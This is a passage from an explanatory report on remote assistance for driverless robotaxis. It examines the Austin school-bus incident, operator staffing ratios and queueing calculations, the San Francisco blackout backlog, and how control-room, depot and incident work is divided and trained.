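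*Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023) proposes a stricter division of responsibility. Software works out which exceptions to the operational design domain would let the vehicle proceed, and offers the operator the resulting paths. The operator decides only whether to allow the exception, while the vehicle remains responsible for driving and for safety. This keeps the operator's job small, but safety may still depend on the operator's decision. The vehicle could steer perfectly and still be on a closed road because the operator wrongly let it enter.

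### What the ADS can check

According to Motional's letter, the car does not proceed if the ADS detects an object in the planned path, whatever the operator has suggested. A similar check can catch a drawn path that runs too close to a wall. In both cases, the ADS can compare the advice with its own measurements.

This does not work for a fact the ADS could not establish itself, such as whether a bus's lights are flashing. The ADS could look for other evidence, such as an extended stop arm or children at the kerb, and stay where it is if that evidence contradicts the operator's answer. Engineers would have to build this comparison for each kind of question.

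None of the seven companies says how often its ADS has rejected advice or accepted wrong advice. Waymo writes that its ADS is designed to refuse unsafe paths and that the company validates this in every software release. However, the ADS may not catch an operator's wrong answer to a factual question, because the path can still look clear.

A vehicle that can avoid obstacles must also obey rules about hazards that are still out of sight. Drivers have to stop for a school bus partly because a child may step out from behind it. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that the cars' sensors for detecting people had remained fully functional as they passed the buses.

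This is only partly reassuring, because a car that promptly detects a child emerging from behind another vehicle can still have too little room to stop. On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near a school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car had detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. Shepardson mentions no remote operator in connection with the crash.

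### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, published its preliminary account of the Austin incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 3 March. According to the account, the incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no central divider and a 35 mph speed limit. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

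An empty Waymo car was coming the other way in the left eastbound through lane and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

After stopping, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An operator in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and none crashed.

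### What could explain the wrong answer

The NTSB's account establishes that the operator's answer was wrong and that the car drove on after receiving it. It does not give a probable cause, and it leaves out what the operator could see, how long the reply took and why the operator chose "No". The headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), went further than the NTSB had.

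The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. It covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" could deny either one. "Active signals" is also vague, and someone in a hurry might think of indicators instead of stop arms. *When Stopping Fails* argues that guidance needs a form that vehicles can interpret safely and without ambiguity, which this "No" did not have. But ambiguity alone does not explain the error, because the vehicle was a school bus with its signals on, and "No" was wrong on either reading.

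An ordinary network delay is unlikely to explain the operator's error. The car had stopped for the bus, and the stop arms were still out when it drove past, so an image a second or two old would probably have shown them too. Waymo's typical delay is much shorter than that. A frozen or blurred image could have misled the operator, as could a single frame captured between flashes of the bus's lights, but the NTSB doesn't mention any of these problems.

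Other traffic may have influenced both the Waymo car and the operator. Shepardson writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car to send its question, whereas the NTSB describes these events without linking them. Four drivers had passed the bus without stopping by the time the operator answered, but nobody has published evidence about how the operator interpreted this.

The NTSB's account better supports the explanation that the cross-check was missing or weak. The car had stopped before it sent the question, so its software had presumably detected some sign of a school bus picking up children. After the operator's one-word answer, nothing in the software kept the car stopped. Without Waymo's logs, we cannot tell whether the ADS detected the stop arms but gave the operator's answer more weight, or never recognised them.

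What a company should fix depends on why the error occurred. According to Waymo's letter, the company immediately withdraws an operator's certification after a mistake and requires retraining before the operator returns to live work. Interiano writes that Aurora investigates how an error occurred and may change its tools or procedures. If the wording of the question misled the operator in Novi, the same wording could still mislead other operators after that person was retrained.

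### The software fix and later incidents

Waymo's earlier school bus incidents had a different cause, according to the recall filing. A software release in August 2025 had changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. When a car was yielding to a school bus, the ADS could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move it out of the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and continued while the stop arm was still out. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour.

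The filing does not mention remote assistance. If the cars in those incidents moved off without requesting help, operators who wait for requests had no chance to correct them.

Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The car on East Oltorf Street stopped and requested help, so it did not repeat the earlier mistake in the same form. The fix may have led more cars to wait beside school buses for an operator's answer, which would make those answers more important, but one incident is not enough to show that it did.

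The incidents continued after the fix. The Austin school district reported another on 14 January 2026, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one more on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

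A recall query does not establish that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Neither outlet reports how many of the later incidents involved an operator, so the wrong answer in January could be an isolated mistake or part of a pattern.

Waymo told reporters in November that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. It had earlier worked with the school district on tests to understand the buses' lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet. These statements include nothing about changes to the question or to the operators' screens or training.

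It is also unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters safely each week and do better than people. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that they may commit such violations ten times as often as human drivers. Human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's violations, but they also drive the vast majority of its cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both groups.

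The NTSB opened its investigation in January and was still investigating in November 2026. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, so in early 2027 at the soonest.

### Crashes that involve a remote operator

Senator Markey asked the companies to describe any crash, disengagement or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, although May Mobility referred him to NHTSA's public crash data. Waymo's letter is dated 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident and two weeks before the NTSB made the operator's answer public.

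Aurora replied only that its operators give advice and do not drive. Nuro reported more than 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents, but did not discuss whether operators had contributed to any other events. Zoox wrote that its federal crash reports would include any role its operators had played.

Tesla did not state in its letter whether any crashes had occurred while an operator was driving a car directly, and the omission is not evidence that there were none. This is the most important gap, because Tesla allows its operators to drive a car directly at up to 10 mph. Waymo's shoulder tool had no record of use in traffic as of mid-February.

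Federal crash reports are a better source than letters to a senator, provided they include who was controlling the vehicle. Without that information, a remote driver's mistake can look like a software fault. An operator's bad advice is harder to trace than bad steering because the ADS is driving at the moment of the crash. Investigators also need to know what the operator told the ADS beforehand and whether the vehicle would have moved without that advice.

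### Trusting the vehicle too much or too little

An operator can also make a mistake by approving a bad plan from the vehicle. Motional's and May Mobility's operators approve plans that their cars generate. A plan usually looks reasonable on the screen because the software has already removed the options it classified as unsafe. A bad plan may therefore differ from a good one only in something the software failed to detect.

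The same thing can happen in remote driving. Shi and colleagues describe a setup where the vehicle suggests a path, perhaps drawn on the camera image, and the driver steers along it by hand. The driver controls every movement but may still follow a wrong path into a closed lane.

The opposite mistake is to overrule a vehicle that is right. This is in effect what happened in Austin, where the car had correctly stopped. The operator may not have realised that "No" would cancel a correct decision, because the question, as the NTSB quotes it, did not show which answer the ADS rated more likely. A message that the car had stopped for what was probably a school bus with its arms out might have made the operator look again. But it might also have encouraged operators to agree without looking, which would do harm whenever the ADS was wrong.

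The simulator studies described earlier offer only indirect evidence on such disagreements. With Bogg and Birrell's amber alert, people made fewer needless interventions but also left more stuck vehicles without help. The alert therefore made them less inclined to act, but not much better at telling which vehicles needed help. A display can reduce both kinds of mistake only if it gives operators evidence they can judge.

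Neither the Scania study nor the one by Schrank and colleagues measured how often people accept a wrong proposal. A direct test would give operators a long series of proposals and count how many bad ones they accepted and how many good ones they rejected. The bad proposals would have to be rare, because people check less carefully when the last hundred were fine. Each participant would therefore need to work for many hours. If one proposal in 200 were wrong, a participant who handled 20 an hour would see one bad proposal every ten hours on average.

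### Ways to catch a wrong answer

Some answers deserve more checking than others, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 cars stop for school buses and each sends an operator the same question the car in Austin sent. The buses' signals are on in 950 cases and off in 50, and operators answer correctly 98% of the time.

| Actual situation | Cars | Operator answers "Yes" | Operator answers "No" |
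|---|---|---|---|
| Signals on | 950 | 931 | 19 |
| Signals off | 50 | 1 | 49 |

Operators answer "No" 68 times, and 19 of those answers are wrong. Although operators are right 98% of the time, more than a quarter of the cars that drive on after a "No" would pass a bus illegally. This is because stopping for a school bus is usually correct, so "No" is rarely the right answer and even a few errors make up a large share of the "No" answers.

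One remedy is to ask a second operator whenever the first answers "No", without showing them the first answer. If the two operators' mistakes were unrelated, the second would repeat only 2% of the 19 errors, so fewer than one car in 1,000 would pass a bus with its signals on. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because two people looking at the same blurred image may misread it in the same way. Only 68 of the 1,000 cars would have to wait for a second answer. At Waymo, where a reply takes seconds on average, the wait would be short on an ordinary day, but the extra checks would lengthen the queue during a surge like the one in San Francisco.

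A company can also require evidence instead of a bare yes or no. For example, when a detection is unclear, the workstation that Schrank and colleagues tested displays "Can vehicle proceed?" and, if the operator allows it, opens another window for checking the prerequisites. The weakness is that the check comes after the operator has decided, when it is tempting to click through it.

For a school bus, the screen could show separate questions about the vehicle type, the lights and the stop arms, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer. The operator could also be asked to mark the folded stop arm on the image, so that the ADS could compare the marked spot with its own detections, which it cannot do with a "No". The extra questions would add a few seconds to every request of this type, including the great majority that operators already answer correctly.

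A stricter rule would keep the car where it is for as long as data from any of its sensors conflicted with the operator's assessment. This works when the car is waiting for a stopped school bus, because the bus will soon drive away and a wrong decision to go could kill a child. But if the ADS kept classifying a puddle as an obstacle, the car could never leave, and correcting such mistakes is one of the main reasons for having operators. Engineers would have to set the rule separately for each hazard, based on how long the hazard is likely to last and how much harm a wrong move could do.

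Information from outside the car could make the question unnecessary. School Bus Fleet also describes a product from HAAS Alert that lets school buses send warnings to approaching drivers. A similar warning sent to an ADS would not depend on the camera images that the car and the operator both use, but it would help only with buses that had the equipment. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have used online tracking apps to keep its cars away from school buses, or put safety drivers in its cars.

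The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem. Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA in November 2025 whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, and the car that passed the bus on Monday 12 January was on the road at 7:55 a.m. A pause would have removed the risk during pick-up and drop-off times, but it would also have left riders without service at some of the busiest times of the day, a much greater inconvenience than a few seconds' wait.

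## How many vehicles one operator can serve

Having a second operator check every "No" would add to a control room's work. The room's capacity for these checks depends on what its operators do between requests. An operator who watches vehicles can follow only a few video feeds at once, while one who answers requests from a shared pool can serve a much larger fleet, as long as the vehicles do not all send requests at the same time.

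*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a report on control rooms from the American research organisation MITRE, distinguishes between assignment-based and queue-based arrangements. When each operator has assigned vehicles, doubling the fleet requires about twice as many operators. A queue requires fewer operators per vehicle, but nobody actively oversees most of the fleet.

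### Watching several vehicles at once

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, attribute much of the disagreement to experiments that mixed watching vehicles with helping them. An operator cannot watch the other vehicles while guiding one, so the number one person can supervise depends on how long the help takes.

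An experiment at Coventry University tested only monitoring, with fleets of three to nine vehicles. Participants' situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and they monitored best with five to seven. They could cope with nine for a while without performing significantly worse. With only three, they tended to micromanage and often called for help for vehicles that did not need it.

These numbers depend on how the researchers set up the task. According to Bogg and Birrell, each vehicle presented a situation designed to prompt a call about once every ten minutes, so a participant with nine vehicles faced 13 or 14 situations in a 15-minute trial, and a participant with three faced four or five. Robotaxis in service presumably get stuck much less often, so operators might manage more feeds, or they might stop paying attention.

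All the feeds also shared one screen, so each picture shrank as the fleet grew, which may account for some of the difficulty of watching nine vehicles. A larger display might raise the limit slightly, but it would not reduce the number of messages, which grows with every added vehicle. Coventry University reports that participants valued clear and timely information from the vehicles but found too many messages distracting.

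A fleet of 3,000 vehicles would need 600 people on duty if each can watch five vehicles, or about 430 if each can watch seven. It would also need other operators to help the vehicles that the watchers pick out. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 operators on duty for a fleet of that size, which is possible only because they wait for vehicles to request help.

Discussions of this subject sometimes cite a much higher number. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes research involving Oregon State University in which one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without an undue workload. A swarm operator can give many robots a common task and accept that a few will fail, but robotaxis carry different passengers on separate trips, and a single stalled car can block an ambulance.

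### Sharing requests among a pool

For operators who answer requests, the number of vehicles matters less than the amount of work the vehicles create. This is the load:

**load = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × handling time in hours**

Multiplying the number of vehicles by the requests each sends per hour and the hours an operator spends on each request gives the number of operators needed if they worked without a pause. In a hypothetical example, a company has 3,000 vehicles on the road, each vehicle sends two requests an hour, and an operator takes 30 seconds, or 1/120 of an hour, to handle each request. The load is 3,000 × 2 × 1/120 = 50 operators. The company has 70 on duty, so they are busy 71% of the time on average.

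The twenty spare operators help cover busy periods, because a hundred requests a minute is only an average and some minutes will bring many more. Call centres plan their staffing with the Erlang C model, which calculates how often a request arrives when every operator is busy.

For *N* operators and a load of *a*, where *a* is smaller than *N*, the calculation has three steps:

1. X = (aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − a)
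2. S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!
3. Probability that a request has to wait = X / (S + X)

X represents the cases in which all operators are busy, and S those in which at least one is free. For requests that have to wait, the average wait is the handling time divided by the number of spare operators (N − a). The table applies the model to the invented company with 70 operators and 30-second answers.

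| Load | Time operators are busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 0.5% | 1.5 s |
| 60 | 86% | 15% | 3 s |
| 65 | 93% | 44% | 6 s |
| 68 | 97% | 74% | 15 s |
| 75 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

Service is almost perfect at a load of 50 and still good at 60, but it worsens quickly between 65 and 70. A manager who looks only at average waiting times may therefore get little warning.

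The last row shows what happens if requests rise by half. The vehicles send 150 requests a minute, but 70 operators can answer only 140, so the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than four minutes. If the vehicles then went straight back to 100 requests a minute, the operators would need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

Harder requests increase the load just as more requests do, because they take longer. If operators still received 100 requests a minute but each took 45 seconds, the load would also be 75. In an emergency, requests may become more frequent and also take longer, because operators need more time to understand streets full of stopped traffic and emergency vehicles.

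The size of the pool also matters, because a ratio of operators to vehicles that works for a large fleet can leave a small one with too few operators, even if the vehicles are identical. A smaller company with 300 vehicles, a load of 5 and seven operators has the same ratio as the company in the example, but about 32% of its requests would have to wait, for 15 seconds on average. It would need 12 operators to reduce that share to about 0.6%, so each operator would serve 25 vehicles instead of 43.

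Erlang C assumes that vehicles send requests independently, that any free operator can take any request and that every vehicle waits for its answer. Waymo's operators can take only the types of request they are certified to handle, which divides the pool and makes waiting more likely. Its ADS also resolves many requests before an operator replies, which shortens the queue. The independence assumption is the most serious problem, because a shared cause such as a power cut can make hundreds of vehicles request help within minutes.

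### What Waymo's figures reveal

On 17 February 2026, Waymo reported that it had about 70 operators on duty worldwide and 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per operator on duty. It also reported more than 400,000 rides and more than four million miles a week.

That ratio counts every vehicle in the fleet, including those charging or under repair, so each operator probably serves fewer than 43 active cars. It also leaves out staff who are off duty. Keeping 70 desks occupied for all 168 hours of the week takes 11,760 hours of work, or 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for breaks and holidays. Counting employees instead of occupied desks gives about ten vehicles per operator.

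The same figures give a rough upper limit on operator time per ride. With 70 people on duty at all times, about 42.3 million seconds of operator time are available each week. That is 106 seconds for each of 400,000 rides, or a little under 11 seconds per mile. Because Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides, the actual limit should be slightly lower, unless "approximately 70" was rounded down.

This limit is a poor guide to how often cars send requests, because it includes the time operators spend waiting. If operators are busy 70% of the time and take ten seconds per request, they could handle about seven requests per ride. If they are busy 30% of the time and take a minute per request, they could handle about one request for every two rides. Waymo's figures are consistent with either case. Operators also spend some of their time on cars that are between rides.

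In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo withholds the request rate as a trade secret but says that requests per mile have fallen materially and that the number of requests does not grow in proportion to mileage. If that continues, each operator can serve more vehicles without working harder. Waymo would also need to publish its operators' workload, or at least its waiting times, for outsiders to distinguish that improvement from an understaffed control room.

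A more direct measure comes from Cruise, a former robotaxi operator. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas. At that rate, one operator working without a pause could have served 25 to 50 cars. Cruise said it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, which would have kept each assistant busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. These are company statements about a service that no longer exists, so they are a poor guide to current fleets.

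None of the other six companies that wrote to the senator gave a ratio. May Mobility says only that it employs "a relatively small number" of operators. In its letter, Waymo calls its operator-to-vehicle ratio confidential, although it gives the number of operators on duty and the size of the fleet. The company may be protecting a more detailed figure, such as the ratio in each city at each hour. That figure would also be more useful, because a weekly average can hide an evening with too few operators.

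### Choosing a ratio

Rudin and colleagues conclude that no single ratio of vehicles to operators suits every control room, and describe two ways to choose one. In one, a company measures how much of a shift an operator spends overloaded, then reduces the number of vehicles per operator until overload is rare enough for the risk involved. Researchers can divide the operator's workload into cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech demands.

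The other method tests the whole service. The company assigns more vehicles to each operator until something fails, then sets its ratio near that point. The US aviation regulator takes a similar approach to commercial drones. A drone company proposes its own ratio of aircraft to pilots and must show that it works in all intended conditions.

Testing the whole service is simpler and measures what matters to the public, but it only reveals failures that occur during the test. A company might add vehicles for months without trouble and still assign each operator too many to handle in a city-wide emergency. Its tests would need to include many simultaneous requests, which it could simulate without putting cars on the road.

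Hospitals have faced the same trade-off between cost and safety. In a study that Rudin and colleagues cite, researchers compared staffing levels from four to eight patients per nurse and found that eight cost the least but had the highest mortality. The comparison is loose because lives are rarely at risk when a robotaxi waits an extra minute for an operator. But a slow answer also causes problems for people who do not pay for the service, such as drivers behind a stopped car, so a company that considers only its own costs will probably employ too few operators.

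### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and that the power cut also affected mobile networks. The network disruption raised the possibility that the cars had stopped because they had lost contact with the control room.

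Waymo's later account points to a queue instead. In a filing of 30 January 2026 to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark traffic signals |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and operators take longer to respond |
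| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the work of parking cars or returning them to depots |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where power is still out |

For the first five hours, the cars had no notable problems with dark signals. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that the scale of the blackout and the system's caution at dark junctions had together caused the problem as the evening went on. The surge also coincided with nightfall, which may have made the junctions harder to judge, but Waymo does not mention this.

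According to the filing, a car that has requested confirmation at a dark signal waits until an operator deals with the request. This caution removed one of the usual limits on the queue's length, because requests that the ADS might ordinarily have resolved by itself stayed in the queue, and the cars that had sent them stayed at the junctions.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. Waymo has not published the number of operators on duty that day. If there were 70, as in February, and each answer took 30 seconds, one request from each car would have occupied the entire worldwide pool for about six minutes. A car driving through the blackout could meet another dark signal soon after leaving the last one, and Waymo's customers in other cities needed the same operators.

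The filing also reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car, by the commission's definition, could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest manually. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion and behind other stationary vehicles, and that only an expert review of each case could establish whether the car needed help. The total is therefore probably higher than the number of cars that waited for operators at dark signals. It also does not show how long the longest waits were.

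The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than vehicles. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage well.

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

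City staff who tried to get the cars moved also had to wait. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's director of emergency management, told the hearing that her department had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, which held up the people best placed to say which stopped cars mattered most.

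Erlang C would have underestimated this backlog even with the right average rate because, as Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes, some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator can tell a car that it may cross a junction, but the car can't move while another Waymo car is in its way. Operators may have to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each request as a separate case and gives it to whoever is free.

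### Reducing the load

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more context and lets it cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. This can replace hundreds of separate answers with one decision. Because a mistake in that decision, such as marking the wrong area, can affect hundreds of cars, each car still has to check every junction itself.

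Waymo says it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. Such checks cause little disruption when a city has a few dozen robotaxis, but with 1,000, cars waiting for confirmation can block streets. A company that expands quickly therefore needs to review its old precautions, including those that have never caused trouble.

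Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. In the invented example, where the backlog grows by 10 requests a minute, a manager who acts after five minutes has 50 requests to clear, compared with 550 after 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge in San Francisco and the suspension of service. The alert reduces the load only if someone has the authority and a plan to act on it.

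Another option is to take vehicles off the road, as Zoox does when its operators become too busy. In the example, removing a third of the vehicles would bring the load from 75 back to 50. This works best early, because a car waiting in a junction for an operator's answer cannot drive back to its depot. Vehicles may also leave the road gradually, as when Waymo suspended its service in San Francisco but let riders finish the trips they had started.

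Companies can also shorten the handling time. If operators took 20 seconds instead of 30, a load of 75 would fall to 50. Better displays and easier questions could save that time without doing harm. Pressure to hurry would do harm, because an operator who answers faster by looking less carefully may send a car past a school bus. Waymo measures its operators by both correctness and handling time.

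Extra staff are the most obvious remedy, but they are hard to find at short notice. Rudin and colleagues recommend floating staff who can join whichever team is busiest, and cite a team of nurses at UCLA Health in Los Angeles trained to work in several departments. Waymo can shift work between centres, but this adds no capacity when every centre is already answering requests from the same queue. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, said Waymo needed to expand its staff and have access to a much larger workforce in emergencies. According to SFCTA, the company's representatives declined to say when it would increase capacity.

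When requests have to queue, the order in which operators answer them matters. Software could put a car that blocks a fire station ahead of one parked at the kerb, even if the parked car sent its request first. The operators' total load would stay the same, but the waits would do less harm. Waymo told the hearing that it was creating a triage-type system for prioritising operational issues. SFCTA does not say whether this system sorts requests from cars or problems reported by staff and city officials, or whether it uses AI.

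An AI model could in principle also answer some requests. The seven companies' letters describe software that assigns requests to operators, but not AI that ranks or answers them in an operator's place. Checks of whether a car is empty or clean would be a sensible place to start, because they involve only the inside of the car and a mistake rarely endangers anyone. Questions about the road are riskier, because a model trained on the same kind of data as the ADS may misread a scene in the same way. Using such a model would shorten the queue but could remove the independent judgement that the request was meant to obtain.

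## How the work is divided in and around the control room

A taxi driver does many jobs besides driving, such as reminding passengers to fasten their seat belts, talking to the police after a crash and cleaning the back seat. A company that removes the driver has to give these jobs to other people, so answering assistance requests is only part of the work that people still do.

### The jobs that replace a driver

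| What a taxi driver would do | Who usually does it in a driverless service |
|---|---|
| Steer, brake and watch the road | The ADS |
| Work out an unusual road layout | The ADS, with advice from an operator |
| Help or calm a passenger | Rider support staff or an operator |
| Deal with a crash and the police | Senior incident staff |
| Get a broken-down car off the road | A field crew |
| Clean and charge the car | Depot staff |
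| Stop work in dangerous weather | Control-room managers |

Companies differ in whether operators also handle rider support. Motional's operators have no access to the car's interior cameras or audio, so someone else has to deal with a worried passenger. At Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, the same person does both jobs. The news outlet KrASIA describes a typical day for an operator it calls Lan Zhi, who may phone one passenger about an unfastened seat belt, contact another about lost earphones and then guide a car around a closed road.

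Separating passenger support from vehicle assistance protects passengers' privacy and lets operators concentrate on the road, but some problems require both. If a passenger opens a door in traffic, for example, one employee may need to speak to the passenger while another advises the car. Rudin and colleagues suggest that companies seat the two teams near each other and give them shared displays.

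Some staff also have to be near the cars, because operators cannot recharge them remotely. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, reports that traffic jams in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 drained the batteries of many autonomous cars, which then made the jams worse. He compares the people who update, clean and retrieve robotaxis with those who look after shared scooters. He was commenting on an interview by Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, with a Waymo depot worker who has found human faeces on the back seats.

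### The response to the Santa Monica collision

The collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows how these jobs connect. A Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger near a primary school and was empty when it hit a nine-year-old girl. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped almost immediately, still in its lane, and the girl got up and walked to the kerb.

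An operator in Novi, Michigan, then called 911, the US emergency number. The same operator later gave the car directions to the kerb further along the street, where it stayed until the Santa Monica police arrived. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

A taxi driver would have braked, phoned and parked without help, and could also have got out to look after the girl. The operator had to assess the scene from another state and direct the emergency services to a street the operator may never have seen. Rudin and colleagues recommend showing control-room staff the vehicle's exact location and number of passengers on screen, so they can pass these details on at once.

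Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it designs its cars to pull over after a collision, whether or not an operator has confirmed it. In Santa Monica, however, the car stayed in its lane until the operator directed it to the kerb. Staying put may have been safer while the girl was still close to the car. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the delay or give the times of the 911 call and the later move.

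### Waymo's tiers

Waymo divides its operators' work by difficulty and has a certification test for each type of request. Operators' accounts include only the tools they are certified to use, and operators cannot change these permissions themselves.

The senior Event Response Team handles collisions, deals with the police, speaks to riders, collects data for reports to regulators and arranges towing. The NTSB identifies the person who called 911 in the Santa Monica case only as a remote assistance agent, so it is unclear whether this team handled the response.

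The whole Event Response Team works in the United States. Waymo has control rooms in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and about half of its operators are Filipino staff in the Philippine control rooms. They need a driving licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Outside contractors oversee their work under Waymo's supervision. A company spokesperson said the arrangement was part of an effort to expand worldwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026).

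Staffing in distant time zones can spare people from working at night. Rudin and colleagues call this a "follow the sun" schedule. The Philippines is 15 hours ahead of Arizona, so a shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Phoenix would run from noon to 9 p.m. in Manila. Waymo does not say whether it schedules its centres this way.

Contractors also make it easier to expand, because a company can set its requirements in a contract and leave the hiring to the contractor. Rudin and colleagues warn that this works less well when tools and procedures change often, as they do in a young industry. For instance, a new rule about school buses has to reach every contractor's staff before they answer another question about school buses.

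Dividing requests by difficulty works only if software can identify a difficult request before a person sees it. The question about the school bus in Austin needed only a one-word answer, but a wrong answer could have killed a child. The operator who got it wrong was in Michigan, so the error is not evidence that overseas operators are less reliable.

### Training, shifts and breaks

The companies' letters and KrASIA's interviews give the following details about training and working hours.

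| Company | Training | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Courses, shadowing and assisted practice | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk |
| May Mobility | Several days of classes, then simulations and supervised work with vehicles | 6 h 55 min of active work | 10 minutes per 75 minutes worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | Classes, time behind the wheel and simulated cases | Typically 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch |
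| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, simulations and supervised live work | Nine hours in the examples given | Operators can log out when tired |
| Motional | About 60 days of classes, closed-course practice and supervised work | Not given | Not given |
| Pony.ai | About a month, then about six months of one-to-one supervision | Not given | Not given |

Aurora's operators work three days one week and four the next, averaging 42 hours a week including breaks. Long shifts mean fewer handovers and more days off, but operators have to stay alert for longer, sometimes through the night. Aurora gives operators fatigue training, and it gives them time off if they report being too tired to work.

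May Mobility's schedule includes 80 minutes of breaks in a working day of eight and a quarter hours. Some participants in the Scania study were bored after an hour and a half, so a break every 75 minutes seems sensible. Error rates by hour of the shift would be the best evidence for choosing between schedules, but none of the companies has published them.

The companies also look for people with different backgrounds. Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers, while Tesla prefers candidates with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience. May Mobility requires remote operations experience and strongly prefers a degree in a related field. A former driver may recognise a dangerous junction more quickly, and an engineer may better understand why the ADS has stopped.

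New operators at Pony.ai spend part of their first weeks learning local roads and pick-up points. One operator, whom KrASIA calls Yu Fei, had studied art and drew maps to help her remember the roads and pick-up points. Having an experienced colleague beside her was reassuring, and she felt the difference when she began working alone.

### What performance measures encourage

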